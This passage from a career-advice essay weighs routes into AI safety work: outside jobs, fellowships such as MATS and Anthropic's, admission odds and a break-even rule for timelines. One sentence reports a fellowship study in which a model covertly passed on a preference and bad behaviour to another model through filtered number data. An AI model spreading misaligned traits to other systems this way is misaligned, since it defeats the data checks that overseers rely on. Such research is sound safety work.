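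Another study seems to contradict the payroll figures. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) describes Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu's finding that 7.3% of recent US graduates were unemployed in summer 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who wanted to be a developer but took a job in a shop counts as employed. The payroll figures are the better guide for this plan, which depends on getting a technical job.

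The payroll records also show that employers have mainly cut back on hiring young people, while the rate at which young workers leave or lose jobs in the most exposed occupations has fallen. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on separate government records, likewise attributes most of the fall in early-career employment in exposed industries to reduced hiring. A junior developer who already has a job is therefore much better placed than a graduate without one, and should be slow to give it up for several months of full-time study.

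The graduate in the example should treat five applications to outside jobs as a minimum. Five could easily produce no offers in this market, and the adviser's split makes more sense for someone who already has an income. They should keep applying after the first 20, including to hospitals, government departments and manufacturers that need software but attract fewer applicants than famous technology companies. A job where senior engineers review their work is worth some loss of pay or prestige, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment has grown faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice and mentoring. If the graduate hasn't found a technical job by the summer of 2027, they can still finish and publish the reproduction, then apply again with it as evidence.

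## The case for fellowships and applying now

The graduate in the example took an outside job only because nobody in AI safety made them an offer. Critics of "get experience first" think many people never properly try the direct routes into the field. They argue that a fellowship teaches safety research directly, that AI could automate much of this research before people who prepare slowly can use what they learned, and that people can start useful work before anyone hires them.

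### What fellowships offer

Fellows start safety research straight away, under a mentor who does it for a living, while people in most outside jobs learn engineering and leave the research for later. If the project goes well, fellows finish with a published result and a reference from their mentor, the kind of reference employers trust most.

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentors from the lab's own research staff propose projects, and fellows choose one and work on it for four months, with about $15,000 a month to spend on computing. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, previous machine learning experience or published papers. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. In one project, fellows trained a "student" model on number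 sequences from a "teacher" model with a preference for owls, and the student picked up the preference. Bad behaviour spread between models in the same way, even when the fellows filtered the data.

This programme has no formal requirements, but Anthropic launched the pilot, with 10 to 15 places for six months, mainly to help mid-career technical professionals move into safety. Applicants should also check which track they are choosing, because the cohort starting in January 2027 has tracks in machine learning systems and reinforcement learning as well as safety and security, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*.

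OpenAI (2026) announced its own Safety Fellowship in April. The pilot runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors. OpenAI says it puts research ability ahead of credentials, but it requires references. Applications closed in May, and OpenAI may not run a second round.

MATS is a larger fellowship and is independent of the labs, though some of its mentors work at them. Applications for summer 2027 open on December 17, 2026. The programme lasts 12 weeks and comes with a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 of computing. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and over 80% of them get it, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. A fellow who stays on would spend 9 to 15 months in all, about as long as the one-year intermediate job, all of it on safety research.

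MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier in 2026, it reported 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025. The figures are compatible because the newer one includes 2025 graduates, who have had less time to find work. Neither figure measures how many alumni join a frontier lab. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the 80% he quoted there included independent researchers living on grants.

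Fellowships suit future research contributors much better than people who want implementation roles. OpenAI's fellows get no access to its internal systems, and Anthropic's mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Neither group learns much about changing a live product.

### The odds of getting in

The obvious objection to fellowships is that most applicants don't get a place. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists admission rates for three programmes. SPAR, a part-time online fellowship, took about 20% of those who applied to three to five projects in autumn 2025. MATS took about 5% of applicants for summer 2026. The Anthropic Fellows Program received more than 2,000 applications for 32 places in its autumn 2025 cohort, so it accepted at most 1.6%.

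If 1.6% of applicants get in and 35% of fellows later join Anthropic, about 0.6% of applicants end up with a job there. This estimate is rough because the 1.6% comes from a single cohort and the 35% covers all past cohorts. The pilot and the autumn 2025 cohort had fewer than 50 planned places between them, so most of the 200-plus fellows were in other cohorts, where the odds may have been different. The 0.6% also averages over all applicants, including those with almost no chance, and leaves out fellows who found safety jobs elsewhere. Without the same figure for people who apply directly to Anthropic's safety teams, we can't tell which route is harder.

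Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 126 (5.7%) got offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which appears to be an internal analysis and not an official publication. The largest cut came before mentors reviewed anyone, when a scoring system that used a language model to grade applications removed 1,187 people.

For empirical research, research skills made up half of that score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Software engineering was 30% of the technical part, so it was worth about a tenth of the total, while machine learning engineering was worth about a sixth. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the projects they had chosen. Under this formula, several years of general software engineering would have added little to an applicant's score.

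Successful applicants have usually done research already. *Roadmap through AI safety programs* estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the typical person accepted to a full-time fellowship has one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference, or something equivalent. Kidd said that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average, and that many people should stay in academia through a PhD. There are plenty of exceptions, since the median MATS fellow is 27 and about 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree.

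Preparing for a full-time fellowship doesn't have to take years in an outside job, though. *Roadmap through AI safety programs* suggests working up to one through short courses and then part-time fellowships such as SPAR, which are unpaid but fit around a full-time job. The aim is to produce a first strong result, which may take several part-time fellowships in a row.

### Whether the fellowship makes the difference

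A programme that picks people who would nearly all have found safety jobs anyway will have an excellent placement rate even if it teaches them nothing. To rule this out, a programme has to compare its fellows with similar people who didn't take part. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS and Anthropic's, and found that none had published such a comparison.

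Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, points to a survey in which 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Such motivated people might well have got into the field without a fellowship. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. The two groups should be about equally able, so any later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the fellowship. The programmes already have the application scores, but most are too small to make this comparison without pooling their data.

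Kidd replied in the comments that MATS mainly tries to speed up talented people, some of whom would have reached the same point without it. In an earlier survey, 78% of the alumni who responded said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. About a quarter said MATS had brought publication forward by at least a month. These are the alumni's own guesses, and combining "possibly" with "probably" makes the 78% look like stronger evidence than it is.

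In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 alumni said better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 cited a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were more likely to answer, but few outside jobs provide contacts and references in AI safety, so fellowships probably do help, though by less than the placement rates suggest. The evidence for outside jobs is even weaker, since 80,000 Hours has no placement rate for people who take one first.

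A fellowship may also count for less as more people complete one. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes in 2026. Kidd said MATS often won't be enough to get someone hired if they leave without a strong piece of work.

### If time is short

Short timelines are the other main argument against waiting. Someone who expects AI to automate most safety research in a few years may not have two years to spend on preparation.

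A simple rule shows how much those years have to achieve. Suppose a person has T years left in which their safety work would be useful, and could either apply now or spend s years outside first. Each option has a chance of success, p, and a value for each year in the safety job, v. Applying now is worth T × p(now) × v(now), while waiting is worth (T − s) × p(later) × v(later). Waiting therefore comes out ahead only if it multiplies p × v, the expected impact per year, by more than

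T / (T − s).

| Useful years left (T) | Improvement needed after 1 year outside | Improvement needed after 2 years outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 times | 1.25 times |
| 6 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 3 times |

Suppose an engineer has a 2% chance of getting a safety job now and would have a 5% chance after two years outside, and the job would be equally valuable either way. This 2.5-fold improvement justifies waiting if six useful years remain, but not if only three do.

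The rule is illustrative and depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that years outside the labs contribute nothing to safety, which is wrong for someone at the UK AI Security Institute. It counts every useful year equally, although the last years before automation might matter most. It also assumes people get only one attempt, which makes waiting look better than it is.

80,000 Hours puts personal fit ahead of timelines in its advice on PhDs, partly because roles vary so much in impact, and people vary so much in how well they suit them, that the right path can easily make up for a late start. A 1.5-fold gain from better fit is quite believable. The argument is weaker if only three years are left, because the gain then has to be threefold. 80,000 Hours was assuming a longer horizon, with transformative AI plausible by the end of the 2030s. With 13 years left, two years outside the labs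 would need to bring only a 1.18-fold gain.

80,000 Hours adds that uncertainty about timelines lowers the expected loss from delay, and the rule partly supports this. Someone who thinks T is equally likely to be 3 or 15 expects nine useful years on average, so two years outside would have to multiply their prospects by 9/7, or about 1.29. If they were sure T was 3, those two years would have to triple their prospects.

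Recent evidence makes a long T harder to defend than it was a few years ago. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. AI may even overtake humans in research taste. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks.

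Neither result gives a value for T. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect rapid AI progress but argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly. They also argue that AI is improving more slowly at open-ended work than at work that is easy to check. Some safety work is open-ended, such as deciding whether a test measures the right danger, so people may remain useful there for longer.

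Competition may also grow while someone waits. Kidd estimated that the AI safety field was growing by about 25% a year and applications to MATS by about 50%. If both trends continued for two years and applied to lab jobs too, there would be about 1.44 times as many applicants for each position. An engineer would have to improve a good deal just to keep the same chance of being hired. However, some teams are growing much faster than the field, and Kidd said Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling each year.

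### Starting without a post

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* is an essay by someone who began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months mostly on applications. The writer concluded that people in this position can get better at looking competent without becoming more competent. The essay's alternative is to pick a risk, find out who is already working on it, and offer them specific help for free.

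The advice is for people who have short timelines, have struggled to get a position, can motivate themselves and have enough money to live on. Despite the title, the essayist doesn't discourage anyone with a good chance at a job from applying. The best example in the discussion is a volunteer who helped a small organisation so reliably that its head put him in charge. But that organisation runs websites and other resources for the field, and a frontier lab is unlikely to let a volunteer work on its private code.

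Someone aiming for a lab can adapt the idea by working on things its researchers use in public. They could fix a problem in an open-source testing tool, or check whether a published result holds on a different model and send the findings to the researchers who published it. If a researcher reviews the work over several months, the volunteer may also get a useful reference.

Money is the main obstacle to doing this full-time. One commenter recommends having enough savings to last at least six months longer than the planned time off, and preferably a year longer, so a year off would require 18 to 24 months of living costs. Others advise anyone with dependants or large debts to put a stable income first. Coefficient Giving (a philanthropic funder) and BlueDot both offer grants for career changes. *Roadmap through AI safety programs* says the move typically takes a year or more.

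Lack of supervision is harder to fix with savings. 80,000 Hours says that many people find independent study tough because it has much less structure and mentoring. A beginner can spend three months on an experiment that an experienced researcher would have stopped in the first week. One commenter advises against independent work as a first job, arguing that people straight out of college benefit from at least six months with a boss.

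Most people can avoid much of this by starting in their spare time. Commenters suggest four to eight hours a week alongside a job, which adds up to 200 to 400 hours a year, enough for a serious reproduction of a paper. This lets people find out whether they enjoy the work while keeping their salary. However, it is slow, which may be hard to accept for someone who believes they have three useful years left.

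### What it costs to apply

The initial MATS application takes a few hours, and applicants who reach the coding test in the empirical track spend another three to five hours on it. Some mentors ask for more. Kidd mentioned one who sets a 10-hour research task, but applicants can publish what they produce. MATS doesn't count earlier rejections against anyone, and about a quarter of its summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

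A rejection is also weak evidence that someone lacks ability. In another apparently internal analysis, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did afterwards. The analysis covers only admitted applicants, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have done. But it suggests that selectors often can't tell good candidates apart.

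Applications to frontier labs deserve more care, because a rejected applicant may have to wait before reapplying, as Anthropic requires. It makes sense to spend a weekend improving one, but rarely two years.

The break-even rule changes if people can apply now and still take the outside job if they are rejected. Skipping the first application then makes sense only if the job they could get now is worth less than the chance of a better one later. For someone with six useful years left who spends two of them outside and then has a 20% chance of being hired, the later job would have to be 7.5 times as valuable per year as the one available now (6/4, or 1.5, divided by 0.2). This assumes that applying takes little time and that an early rejection doesn't hurt later applications. Few people could expect to become that much more useful in two years, so most should apply first and take the outside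 job if they are rejected.
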